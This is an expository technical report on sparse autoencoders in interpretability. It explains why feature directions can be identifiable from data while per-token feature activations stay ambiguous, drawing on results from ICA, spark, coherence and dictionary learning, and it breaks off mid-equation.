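# What interpretability can claim when feature directions are identifiable but feature activations are not

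## What is a feature direction, and what is a feature activation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks' internal computations, not just their inputs and outputs. Researchers today usually study transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written x. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, x has 768 entries. Later layers compute from these vectors, so the vectors must contain anything the network has computed about a token by that point.

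Interpreting x one entry at a time, treating each entry as a neuron with its own meaning, only sometimes works. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers turned to other units of analysis, above all directions, because of polysemantic neurons.

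A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to such a pattern, and that the concept's presence on a token shows up as some multiple of the pattern inside x. In symbols,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where d_j is the feature direction for concept j and z_j, the feature activation, is the amount of it on this token. The direction is the same for every token. The activation changes from token to token and is usually zero. (The vocabulary is unfortunate. Anyone with access to the network can read off the activation vector x exactly, while a feature activation z_j is a quantity somebody has to infer.)

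In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate the addition with an experiment. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The vector for the picture of both was close to the sum of the other two vectors. Ten further examples supported this pattern against a baseline, and the same test on raw pixels did not show it.

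Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts have linear directions, from a weak version, that some do. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one. The difference between directions and activations matters only where the equation roughly holds, so the rest of this discussion assumes that it does.

### More features than dimensions

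A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the smallest case, where a single number, x = z₁ − z₂, stores two features that are each on with probability p. If x is 1, only feature 1 is on. If x is −1, only feature 2 is on. If x is 0, either both are on or neither is. A decoder that reads positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 is therefore wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, that is one token in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. Using x for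 feature 1 alone and always guessing "off" for feature 2 would produce ten times as much total squared error as this decoder. The best purely linear decoder of x = z₁ − z₂ accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

So superposition causes little error when features seldom occur together, and the error occurs on the tokens where they do. Shi and colleagues give a second example, in which three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A simple decoder exactly recovers any feature that is on alone. But if all three are on equally, their directions cancel and x is zero, just as it is when no feature is on.

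Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues state. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if you rotate two perpendicular feature directions together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular.

### The sparse autoencoder

The candidate directions form the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary, and the feature activations for one token form a list z, called the code. The equation above becomes x ≈ Dz. If the directions exist, the task is to find one D that works for all tokens and, for each token, a z with few nonzero entries. The set of features with nonzero entries is the support of the code.

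Older methods from signal processing solve an optimisation problem afresh for every x (per-input sparse inference). That is slow over billions of tokens. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces it with a formula. An encoder computes the code in one step,

z = σ(Wx + b),

and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector as Dz, usually plus a constant vector that can be ignored here. W is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. The function σ produces the zeros. It may be a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and discards the rest. Training adjusts W, b and D together to make the reconstruction error ‖x − Dz‖² small. The ReLU version usually adds a penalty on the sum of the entries of z, and designers then hold the columns of D at length one. Without that constraint, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink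 every activation and lengthen every column to match, which lowers the penalty without making the code any sparser.

In practice, dictionaries have far more columns than x has entries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and allow 40 active features per token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) takes directions from a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-3-270M, whose activation vectors have 640 entries.

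Training an SAE produces both a decoder and an encoder. The decoder holds the feature directions, with d_j as column j of its matrix D. The encoder estimates the activations using its own weights W, and row j of W need not point the same way as d_j. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes a method that keeps a trained decoder, discards the encoder and solves for each token's code by optimisation, which changes the activations but not the directions.

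The training objective rewards a code z for reconstructing x and for being sparse. It has no term that compares z with the activations that actually produced x, because those are unknown. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the columns "candidate" directions and the entries of z "candidate" activations.

Most published claims about features depend on the encoder. Claims that a feature fired on some word, how often it fires, and how the model's behaviour changes when someone sets it to zero all rely on entries of z. Feature labels also depend on the encoder. Barez and colleagues describe the standard labelling pipelines, which collect the inputs with the highest activations for a feature and infer a concept from them. A label such as "legal language", attached to a column of D, therefore summarises what the encoder returned on a sample of text. But researchers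 can use the columns for some purposes without running the encoder, such as adding d_j to an activation vector or measuring the angle between two directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let x have two entries and let there be three features, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1).

The third direction has length √2 rather than 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), independently of the others, so there are eight possible codes. Features 1 and 2 are each on with probability 0.2, and feature 3 with probability 0.04. Suppose feature 1 marks French text, feature 2 marks legal text and feature 3 marks recipes. The model computes an output from x with the weights g = (1, 0.5), so the output is the first entry plus half the second.

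| Features on | Code z | Activation vector x | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.6144 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.1536 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.1536 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.0384 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.0256 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.0064 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.0064 | 2 |
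| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.0016 | 3 |

Six of the codes each produce a unique activation vector. The other two both produce x = (1, 1), which arises either from features 1 and 2 together (a French legal text) or from feature 3 alone (a recipe). Given x = (1, 1), the source is features 1 and 2 60% of the time (0.0384 out of 0.064) and feature 3 the other 40%. The output is 1.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

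The two codes differ by (1, 1, −1), and D maps this difference to zero because d₁ + d₂ − d₃ = (0, 0). The changes to a code that leave x unchanged make up the null space of D. Here the null space is a line, but for a dictionary of 4,096 features in 768 dimensions it has at least 3,328 dimensions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that infinitely many codes then fit any given x, and that only a further requirement, such as sparsity, can pick one out. In the small example, the on-or-off rule reduces the infinite line of codes to two.

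This ambiguity affects some features more than others. The ambiguous vector occurs on 6.4% of all tokens, but on about 19% of the tokens where feature 1 is on and 64% of those where feature 3 is on. Even an ideal decoder given every probability in the table could explain only 60% of the variance in feature 3's activation, compared with about 90% for features 1 and 2.

Suppose an analyst knows all three directions for certain and sees a token with x = (1, 1). The analyst can claim that one unit of feature 3 adds 1.5 to the output, because that depends only on d₃ and g, but can't claim that the token is from a recipe. Many claims that researchers want to make fall between these two, such as claims about how often a feature is on, how much it contributed to an answer, and what would happen if someone removed it.

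Shi and colleagues call a feature accessible when some decoder of a stated type can read its value to a stated accuracy, and identified when its direction can be recovered from samples of x. They note that a feature can be accessible without being identified. The example shows the opposite case, where the directions are given but no decoder of any type can read the value of feature 3 well.

### Three causes of an uncertain code

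Discussions of unreliable feature activations often run together problems that have different causes and call for different remedies.

One possibility is that x does not contain enough information to determine which features are on, as at (1, 1). A better encoder or more training data won't help, because x is the same in both cases. Someone who can see the text could tell a recipe from a French statute, but no computation that takes only x as input could. A stable dictionary does not rule this problem out. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders reconstruct equally well but disagree about which features are on.

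The encoder may also get an activation wrong even when x determines it. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2) each come from only one code, and feature 1 is on in all three. A standard ReLU encoder, z₁ = max(0, w·x + b), returns 1 on all three only if w = (0, 0) and b = 1. But then it also returns 1 at (0, 0), where no feature is on. So no choice of w and b gets feature 1 exactly right on all the unambiguous tokens, though a lookup table with seven entries would. O'Neill and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap, and better inference can close it if the dictionary is correct.

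The remaining possibility is that two runs of SAE training on the same data end with different directions, different codes, or both, because training starts from random numbers. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so feature 17 in one run may be feature 2,040 in the next, and features have to be matched before the runs can be compared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) pairs each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose direction makes the smallest angle with it, and uses the closeness of the match as a measure of stability.

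Disagreement between runs is the easiest of these to observe, but it isn't a reliable test for the others. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. They present this agreement as a bare minimum. (In this report, "identifiable" refers only to directions, and a code is "recoverable" if x determines it once the dictionary is known.) Two runs might disagree at (1, 1) because x doesn't determine the code, or because one encoder is worse than the other. They might also agree and both be wrong. A sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so two well-trained encoders could easily both return "feature 3" for every token at (1, 1), and both would misdescribe 60% of those tokens.

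## Why can data settle the directions and leave the activations open?

Signal-processing researchers studied this problem long before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models. Their standard example is a party where several people talk at once and microphones around the room record them. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings at any moment are x = Dz, where z_j is the signal from speaker j and the column d_j lists how strongly that speaker reaches each microphone. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for estimating D from the recordings alone. It assumes that the entries of z are statistically independent, meaning that one speaker's signal gives no information about another's. In ICA, the entries of z are called "sources" and D is called the "mixing matrix".

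With at least as many microphones as speakers, anyone who knows D can invert it and, if there is no noise, read off the sources, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. With more speakers than microphones, D has no such inverse. Jutten and Babaie-Zadeh, in their survey *Source Separation*, therefore treat finding D and restoring the sources as two distinct steps and call the second generally much more complex. A dictionary with 4,096 features for 768 entries has the same problem, with features in place of speakers and entries in place of microphones.

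### Identifiable, unique, separable

*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) gives separate conditions for three things an analyst might learn from the distribution of x. Its sequel on complex-valued signals, *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, defines the terms as follows.

- The model is identifiable if every way of writing x as a mixture of independent sources uses the same columns, up to order and scale.
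- It is unique if, in addition, every such way gives each source the same distribution, up to a shift and a rescaling.
- It is separable if some matrix W turns x back into the sources, up to order and scale, and no W produces the same number of independent outputs in any other way.

Identifiability concerns the directions, and separability concerns the code on each token. Uniqueness falls between the two because it concerns how each activation behaves across many tokens.

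Separability is impossible when there are more sources than entries in x. If W recovers all the sources, then WD must be a diagonal matrix with its rows reordered, so its rank equals the number of sources. But the rank of WD can't exceed the number of entries in x.

However many columns the matrix has, it is identifiable exactly when no two of them are collinear (lie along the same line), provided that no source is Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve). In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2026) credit this result to a 2004 paper by Eriksson and Koivunen. Two sources with collinear columns can't be distinguished from a single source, because their contributions add up along the same line.

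The three features in two dimensions meet this condition. Their activations are independent and on-or-off, so none is Gaussian, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) lie along different lines. An analyst who saw only how often each activation vector occurs could, in principle, work out all three directions up to order and scale, but still couldn't tell whether x = (1, 1) came from a French legal text or a recipe.

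Directions can be identifiable even when the distributions of the activations are not. In an example from their sequel, Eriksson and Koivunen mix four non-Gaussian sources into two observations along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Sources 3 and 4 each contain a Gaussian part, η₁ and η₂. These parts add η₁ + η₂ to the first observation and η₁ − η₂ to the second. These two sums are independent, so we can assign them to sources 1 and 2 instead. This changes the distributions of all four sources but not the observations or the four directions.

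### How the data fix the directions

The obvious statistic to start from is the covariance matrix of x, which for independent sources equals the sum of the terms var(z_j) d_j d_jᵀ. In the example the variances are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.0384, so each entry of x has variance 0.1984 and the covariance between the two entries is 0.0384. But two sources along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances 0.1184 and 0.08, give exactly the same matrix, so we can't tell from covariance alone whether the data came from these two directions or the original three.

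Gaussian sources provide no information beyond their means and covariances, because these completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe this as the old "factor rotation" problem in statistics, in which rotating independent Gaussian sources of equal variance changes their values but not the distribution of the data.

Other distributions leave more evidence, and cumulants are a convenient way to collect it. The first two cumulants of a number are its mean and variance. The third measures lopsidedness, the fourth measures how heavy the tails are, and the sequence continues. For a vector, the n-th cumulant is an array with one entry for every choice of n coordinates, so the second cumulant is the covariance matrix. When the sources are independent,

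κₙ = λ₁ d₁^{⊗n} + λ₂ d₂^{⊗n} + λ₃ d₃^{⊗n} + …

Here λ_j is the n-th cumulant of z_j, and d_j^{⊗n} is the array whose entries are all the products of n entries of d_j. No terms mix two directions, because the joint cumulants of independent quantities are zero.

The third cumulant is enough to exclude the rival pair in the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the sources lay along those directions, its entry for coordinates 1, 1, 1 would equal its entry for coordinates 1, 2, 2, because (−1)² = 1, but the actual values are 0.131 and 0.035.

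The fifth cumulant of x rules out every other set of three directions. The fifth cumulants of the three activations are about −0.088, −0.088 and 0.019, so all three directions contribute to it. In a plane, the arrays b^{⊗5} for any six directions b, no two of them collinear, are linearly independent. Suppose another three directions also reproduced the fifth cumulant of x. Subtracting one sum from the other would give a combination of at most six such arrays that adds up to zero. Because these arrays are linearly independent, every term must cancel, so the two sets contain the same directions.

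In higher dimensions, lower cumulants are often enough. Wang and Seigal show that for a matrix with six columns in four dimensions, the fourth cumulant determines the five columns whose sources are non-Gaussian. The decomposition is unique by Kruskal's criterion, even though five vectors in four dimensions can't be linearly independent. Their fourth powers lie in a larger space, since a vector in four dimensions has 4 entries and its fourth power has 256, of which 35 are distinct.

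Engineers have built methods on this principle. In *Fourth Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures of Sources (FOBIUM)*, Ferréol, Albera and Chevalier (2003) describe a method for radio receivers that finds the columns when there are more transmitters than sensors. In *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) estimate the matrix without assuming sparsity, and they attribute its uniqueness to the independence of the sources. Their algorithm estimates only the matrix, so finding the code for each observation requires other methods.

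Jutten and Babaie-Zadeh give a more visual argument for the special case where usually only one source is active at a time. They plot two sensors against each other for three such sources, and the points gather along three lines through the origin, one for each column of the matrix. A point on one of the lines probably comes from a single source, but a point between the lines could combine any two sources or all three, so it may be unclear which sources were active.

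### Why the code stays open

Suppose now that the analyst knows D exactly. Adding any vector n from the null space to the code still leaves x unchanged. In the example n can be any multiple of (1, 1, −1), so the codes that fit x = (1, 1) are

z = (1 − t, 1 − t, t)

for any number t. Setting t = 0 gives features 1 and 2, t = 1 gives feature 3, and t = ½ gives all three at half strength. Wang and Seigal remark that with more sources than observations "we can no longer recover the sources, but may still recover the mixing matrix".

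Knowing the distribution of the activations narrows the range of t, but often not by much. For example, the activations could be graded instead of on-or-off, each independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that small values are common and large ones rare. The directions are identifiable because none of the activations is Gaussian and the columns haven't changed. No activation can be negative, so t must lie between 0 and 1. The probability density of a code is e^−(z₁ + z₂ + z₃), which on this line is e^−(2 − t), so larger values of t are somewhat more likely. The expected value of z₃ given x = (1, 1) is 0.58, and the middle 90% of the probability runs from 0.08 to 0.97.

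So an analyst who knows the true dictionary, the true distribution and the exact activation vector can conclude only that feature 3 contributed between almost none and almost all of x.

### The exception for discrete sources

Taleb and Jutten (1999) also show, in *On underdetermined source separation*, that when sources outnumber observations, the sources can be restored only up to an arbitrary additive random vector. In terms of D and z, this vector lies in the null space of D and may differ from token to token. The exception is discrete sources, which take values from a fixed list, as in digital communications. Their additive vector is "certain", meaning constant, and a constant shift does little harm. Jutten and Babaie-Zadeh likewise write that discrete sources can be recovered from fewer sensors than sources, and that this is much easier than recovering sparse ones.

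But the features in the example are discrete, and x = (1, 1) still has two codes. A decoder that always returns "feature 3" for this x is exactly right on some of the tokens that have it and wrong by (1, 1, −1) on the others, so no constant correction can fix the error. The exception therefore can't hold for every discrete source and every matrix. It also requires that different permitted codes produce different activation vectors.

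For on-or-off features, this condition fails when the null space of D contains a nonzero vector whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1. The example has such a vector, (1, 1, −1), only by coincidence. If d₃ were (1, 1.2) instead of (1, 1), the null space would still be a line, but the eight codes would give eight different activation vectors, and a lookup table could recover every code. When directions are drawn at random, the probability that two codes give exactly the same activation vector is zero.

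Discreteness can therefore determine the code where linear algebra alone cannot, and the ambiguity at (1, 1) shouldn't be taken as typical of on-or-off features. It is unclear how much this helps with language models. If d₃ were (1, 1.01), the recipe and the French legal text would differ by only 0.01 in one entry, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable again. Even without noise, the right code still has to be found among many, and *Discrete solutions to underdetermined linear systems via sparse-based transform* develops a special optimisation method for this when the matrix is already known.

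More importantly, feature activations in a sparse autoencoder are graded rather than on-or-off, because a ReLU encoder can return any non-negative number. Moving d₃ to (1, 1.2) therefore only changes the line of codes that fit x = (1, 1) to (1 − t, 1 − 1.2t, t), and t can still take any value from 0 to about 0.83. The exception would matter for a feature whose activation takes a few well-separated values, if the activations of the other features on the token do too.

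### One Gaussian source

Eriksson and Koivunen's condition excludes all Gaussian sources, whereas classical ICA, which has equal numbers of sources and observations, allows one. Wang and Seigal analyze the case of one Gaussian source and more sources than observations.

A Gaussian source has no cumulants above the second, so its direction affects only the covariance. The higher cumulants can still reveal the other columns. To find the remaining column, the analyst must find a matrix bbᵀ that adds up to the covariance when combined with suitable multiples of the known d_j d_jᵀ. If two different directions b work, the analyst can't tell from the data which is correct. Wang and Seigal prove that this ambiguity is the only obstacle when no two columns are collinear. In that case, D is identifiable for all independent sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if no linear combination of the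 matrices d_j d_jᵀ equals bbᵀ for a new direction b.

They illustrate failure with the very matrix used here, whose columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For b = (1, 2),

bbᵀ = −d₁d₁ᵀ + 2d₂d₂ᵀ + 2d₃d₃ᵀ.

They then give an explicit example of the ambiguity. Let s₁ and s₂ be exponentially distributed and r₁ and r₂ be standard Gaussians, all independent. With directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and sources s₁, s₂ − r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂, the activation vector is (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂). Changing the third direction to (1, 2) and the sources to s₁ + r₁, s₂ and r₂ gives the same activation vector. In both cases, the sources are independent and the third is Gaussian.

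Only the Gaussian source's column changes in this construction. A theorem that Wang and Seigal use in their proof guarantees that the columns of non-Gaussian sources are always determined. The construction also works only if other sources have a Gaussian part that can be transferred (here s₂ − r₁ + r₂). Eriksson and Koivunen note that a single Gaussian source could be allowed if the Gaussian components of the others were restricted, though they judge the resulting condition too complicated to state formally. If features 1 and 2 were strictly on-or-off and only feature 3 were Gaussian, the switch to (1, 2) would be impossible.

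Two dimensions also allow unusually few identifiable directions. The symmetric 2 × 2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, so any three directions in the plane, no two collinear, give matrices d_j d_jᵀ that span all of it, including every bbᵀ. Higher dimensions allow many more directions. Wang and Seigal show that in I dimensions a generic matrix, roughly one whose entries satisfy no special equations, stays identifiable with one Gaussian source if it has at most I(I − 1)/2 columns. A generic matrix with more than one column above that limit is never identifiable. For the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the limit is 294,528 columns, far above the 4,096 that Nelson and colleagues trained. For the 640 dimensions of Gemma-3-270M, it is 204,480, and the dictionary has about 16,000. A trained dictionary isn't a random matrix, so these figures are only a guide, but the number of features alone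 is unlikely to make directions unidentifiable.

### Which assumptions language features break

These results about directions all assume that the sources are independent, that x equals Dz exactly, and that the analyst knows the full distribution of x. Wang and Seigal tested their algorithm on synthetic data, image patches and protein signalling, which are easier cases than features of text.

Independence is the assumption most clearly in doubt. A feature for "Monday" is rarely on together with one for "Tuesday", and a feature for French text will often accompany one for Paris. Dependence adds terms to the cumulants that mix two or more directions, so the sum above no longer holds. Without independence, one can also always take D to be the identity matrix and z to be x itself, which makes the individual neurons the feature directions and fits any data perfectly. In the example, only the covariance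 of 0.0384 between the two entries of x rules this out, because independent neurons would have a covariance of zero. If independence fails, some other restriction has to replace it, and Jutten and Babaie-Zadeh note that one may drop independence when the sources are sparse.

Exact linearity also fails, because trained autoencoders leave a reconstruction error. If the error were Gaussian noise independent of the features, it would act like a few extra Gaussian sources, and the directions of the non-Gaussian features would still be identifiable. An error that contains nonlinear structure or missing features is more harmful, and the theorems don't establish how far it moves the directions.

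Nobody has the full distribution of x, either. The fourth cumulant of a 768-entry vector has about 15 billion distinct entries, and an analyst would have to estimate each one from a finite sample. Sparse autoencoders don't estimate these entries, so proving that the data determine D doesn't show that training finds it.

These failures weaken the argument that the directions are identifiable, but not the null-space argument, which requires only a dictionary with more columns than rows. Adding n to the code still leaves the reconstruction and its error unchanged. However, dependence between features can make some codes impossible. If no French legal texts existed, features 1 and 2 would never be on together, and an analyst who knew this would always interpret x = (1, 1) as a recipe.

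## When does sparsity make the activations recoverable?

Sparsity is a looser restriction than knowing that French legal texts don't exist. It allows any features to be on for a given token, as long as there are at most k of them.

At x = (1, 1), if at most k features can be active, k = 1 allows only the code for a recipe, (0, 0, 1). Raising k to 2 also allows the code for a French legal text, (1, 1, 0), and k = 3 allows every code of the form (1 − t, 1 − t, t).

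Even when only one code is within the limit, that code may be wrong. About 95% of tokens in the example have at most one feature on, but an analyst who therefore assumed k = 1 would misread every token that has only features 1 and 2 on. All the uniqueness results below compare only codes within the limit, so they don't guarantee the right code for a token whose true code exceeds it.

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though none of the weights is zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no x has two different codes that each have at most k active features.

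To prove this, suppose Dz = Dz′, where z and z′ each have at most k nonzero entries. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z and z′ were different, the columns of D corresponding to those entries would be linearly dependent. This is impossible because spark(D) > 2k, so z = z′.

The converse also holds. If some set of 2k or fewer columns, with nonzero weights, sums to zero, moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same x, each with at most k active features.

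In the example the spark is 3, because no two columns are collinear but d₁ + d₂ − d₃ = 0. Codes with one active feature are unique because the spark is more than twice the number of active features, but codes with two are not, because 3 is less than 4. If activations are graded, even x = (2, 1), which had only one on-or-off code, has two codes, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

If x has N entries and the dictionary has K features, the spark can't exceed N + 1, because any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent. Random columns reach this maximum with probability one. For the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random dictionary would have a spark of 769, and every code with up to 384 active features would be unique. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained use only 40 active features per code.

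Trained columns aren't random, so their spark would have to be checked, and a brute-force check that it exceeds 80 would involve examining about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns. Spark also doesn't measure how close columns are to being dependent. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are independent, but a reconstruction error of 0.01 is enough to mistake one for the other.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

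With noise or reconstruction error, different sparse codes must produce clearly separated activation vectors. Two standard conditions ensure this when the columns have length one.

The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. It is easy to compute, since 4,096 columns form only about 8.4 million pairs. The restricted isometry property (RIP) involves larger sets of columns. It holds at level δ for s active features if

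(1 − δ)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Dw‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖w‖²

for every vector w with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, D roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector.

Now suppose that two codes, each with at most k active features, both reconstruct x with an error of at most ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the RIP holds for 2k active features with δ below 1, it follows that

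‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

The two codes differ by at most a constant multiple of the error ε, so they are equal when ε is zero. Coherence gives the same inequality with (2k − 1)μ in place of δ, provided (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. In the example, μ is 0.71 after d₃ is rescaled to length one, so the condition holds only for k = 1, which is the same limit the spark gives.

Coherence is a very strict test for large dictionaries. Any dictionary of 4,096 unit-length columns in 768 dimensions has a pair whose cosine is at least 0.033 in absolute value (the Welch bound), so coherence can't guarantee unique codes for more than 15 active features. For random columns, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.19, and the guarantee covers at most three active features. These limits are low because coherence treats every pair of columns as if it were as close as the closest pair.

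The RIP allows many more. It comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of measurements when D is known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, quote that field's rule that recovery works when N is at least C·k·log(K/k) for some constant C. With K = 4,096 and k = 40, k·log(K/k) is about 185, so N = 768 is enough if C is no larger than about 4. But the RIP, like the spark, is hard to verify for a particular dictionary, because the inequality has to hold for every set of columns.

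### Learning the dictionary and the codes together

Hillar and Sommer drop the assumption that the analyst knows D and ask when sparse data determine D as well. They prove that if D has a spark greater than 2k and the data contain enough varied codes with at most k active features, then any other dictionary with K columns that explains the data exactly, using at most k active features per token, gives the same columns and activations up to order and scale. The other dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition.

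Suppose k = 1 and the data include each d_j on its own. Then each d_j must be a multiple of some column of any rival dictionary B. Two different d_j can't be multiples of the same column, because they would then be collinear and the spark of D would be 2. B has only K columns, so its columns match those of D one to one.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer use many codes for each support. With enough codes, at least k of them must also share a support in the rival dictionary. The vectors those k codes produce span the same k-dimensional subspace in both dictionaries. A combinatorial lemma then shows that dictionaries whose subspaces match in this way must have matching columns.

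In the example, independence, the assumption behind ICA, determined the three directions but did not determine the code for x = (1, 1). That can't happen under Hillar and Sommer's conditions, because the spark condition makes each code unique once D is fixed. But the example doesn't meet their conditions for k = 2. Sparsity alone then determines neither the directions nor the codes, because any two vectors in the plane that aren't collinear reproduce all the data with two active features per token.

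For sparse dictionary learning, Sun and Huang (2025) prove in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* that the dictionary D is identifiable if the activations are spread out widely enough in a precise geometric sense. To recover the activations, they also assume that every activation vector is sparse and that D allows an analyst to find it by minimising the sum of its absolute values. The first condition can hold when the second fails, so the directions can be identifiable while the activations remain ambiguous.

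Hillar and Sommer's random construction requires k + 1 codes for each possible support. For 4,096 features with 40 active, that is about 10⁹⁸ tokens, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million. Sun and Huang call such sample sizes "usually too large to be practical". Their own theorem requires a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than K²/N, but it concerns the global minimum of an objective, which no known algorithm is guaranteed to find. Both papers also assume exact reconstruction, and Hillar and Sommer left versions with noise to future work.

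### One dictionary, two encoders

Nelson and colleagues show in Theorem 3.2 that fixing the feature directions does not always determine the activations, even when the activations must be sparse. For any k of at least 2, provided that K is at least k + 2 and N is at least k, they construct a dictionary that allows more than one encoding. If a continuous encoder for this dictionary activates at most k features and reconstructs the data to within ε, then another continuous encoder for the same dictionary also activates at most k features and reconstructs equally well, but returns different supports on some inputs.

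The construction puts all K columns in a k-dimensional subspace. For k = 2 the subspace is a plane, and the first four columns point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, κ) and (κ, 1), where κ lies between 0 and 1. Every point in the plane is a combination of the first and second columns and also a combination of the third and fourth. Both combinations vary continuously with x, so if one encoder uses one pair on some input, another encoder can produce the same reconstruction with the other pair. For larger k, the two supports share k − 2 further features, and the only extra requirement is that some reconstruction has a component in the plane spanned by the features they don't share.

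When three features have directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ = d₁ + d₂, one encoder can write every x as x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, and another can write it as (x₁ − x₂)d₁ + x₂d₃. Both reconstruct x exactly, and both sets of activations vary continuously with x.

Theorem 3.2 is an existence result about one deliberately bad dictionary, which most dictionaries don't resemble. For a trained SAE to match the construction, all 4,096 columns would have to lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, and the SAE would then poorly reconstruct any activation vectors that spread across the rest. The theorem does show that finding the same dictionary in every training run doesn't guarantee that the codes agree. Whether trained dictionaries have this problem is an empirical question.

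### Checking only the supports that occur

The ordinary RIP covers every set of 2k features, including sets that never appear in text. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate version. A dictionary satisfies the approximate RIP at level δ if the inequality above holds for every vector w whose nonzero entries lie in the combined support of two randomly chosen tokens. The dictionary can satisfy this condition even if the inequality fails on some set of columns, as long as no two tokens together activate the whole set.

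Their Theorem 3.6 then compares two SAEs trained on the same data. It assumes that both satisfy these conditions:

- The approximate RIP holds with δ below 1.
- For every feature, some two tokens have that feature and no other in common. For any two features, some two tokens with disjoint supports have one each.
- On each support, the activations vary in all k dimensions and fill a region with positive volume.
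- The activation vectors have bounded length, and the reconstruction error is small on every token.
- The activations on each support are the ones that fit x best (the least-squares solution).

The conclusion is that, after reordering and sign changes, the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes each differ by at most a constant times the reconstruction error. The proof first matches supports in one SAE with supports in the other. If two supports in the first SAE share only feature i, their matches in the second also share exactly one feature, which must be the counterpart of i. Once the directions are matched, roughly the same argument as for a known D bounds the difference between the codes.

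After the conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and found that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak. The version above is the corrected one. They also found that the least-squares assumption and the one about disjoint supports are unnecessary. They prove by hand that the corrected assumption gives sufficiently varied batches of codes, a step the Lean proof doesn't cover.

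How small does the error have to be? The theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),

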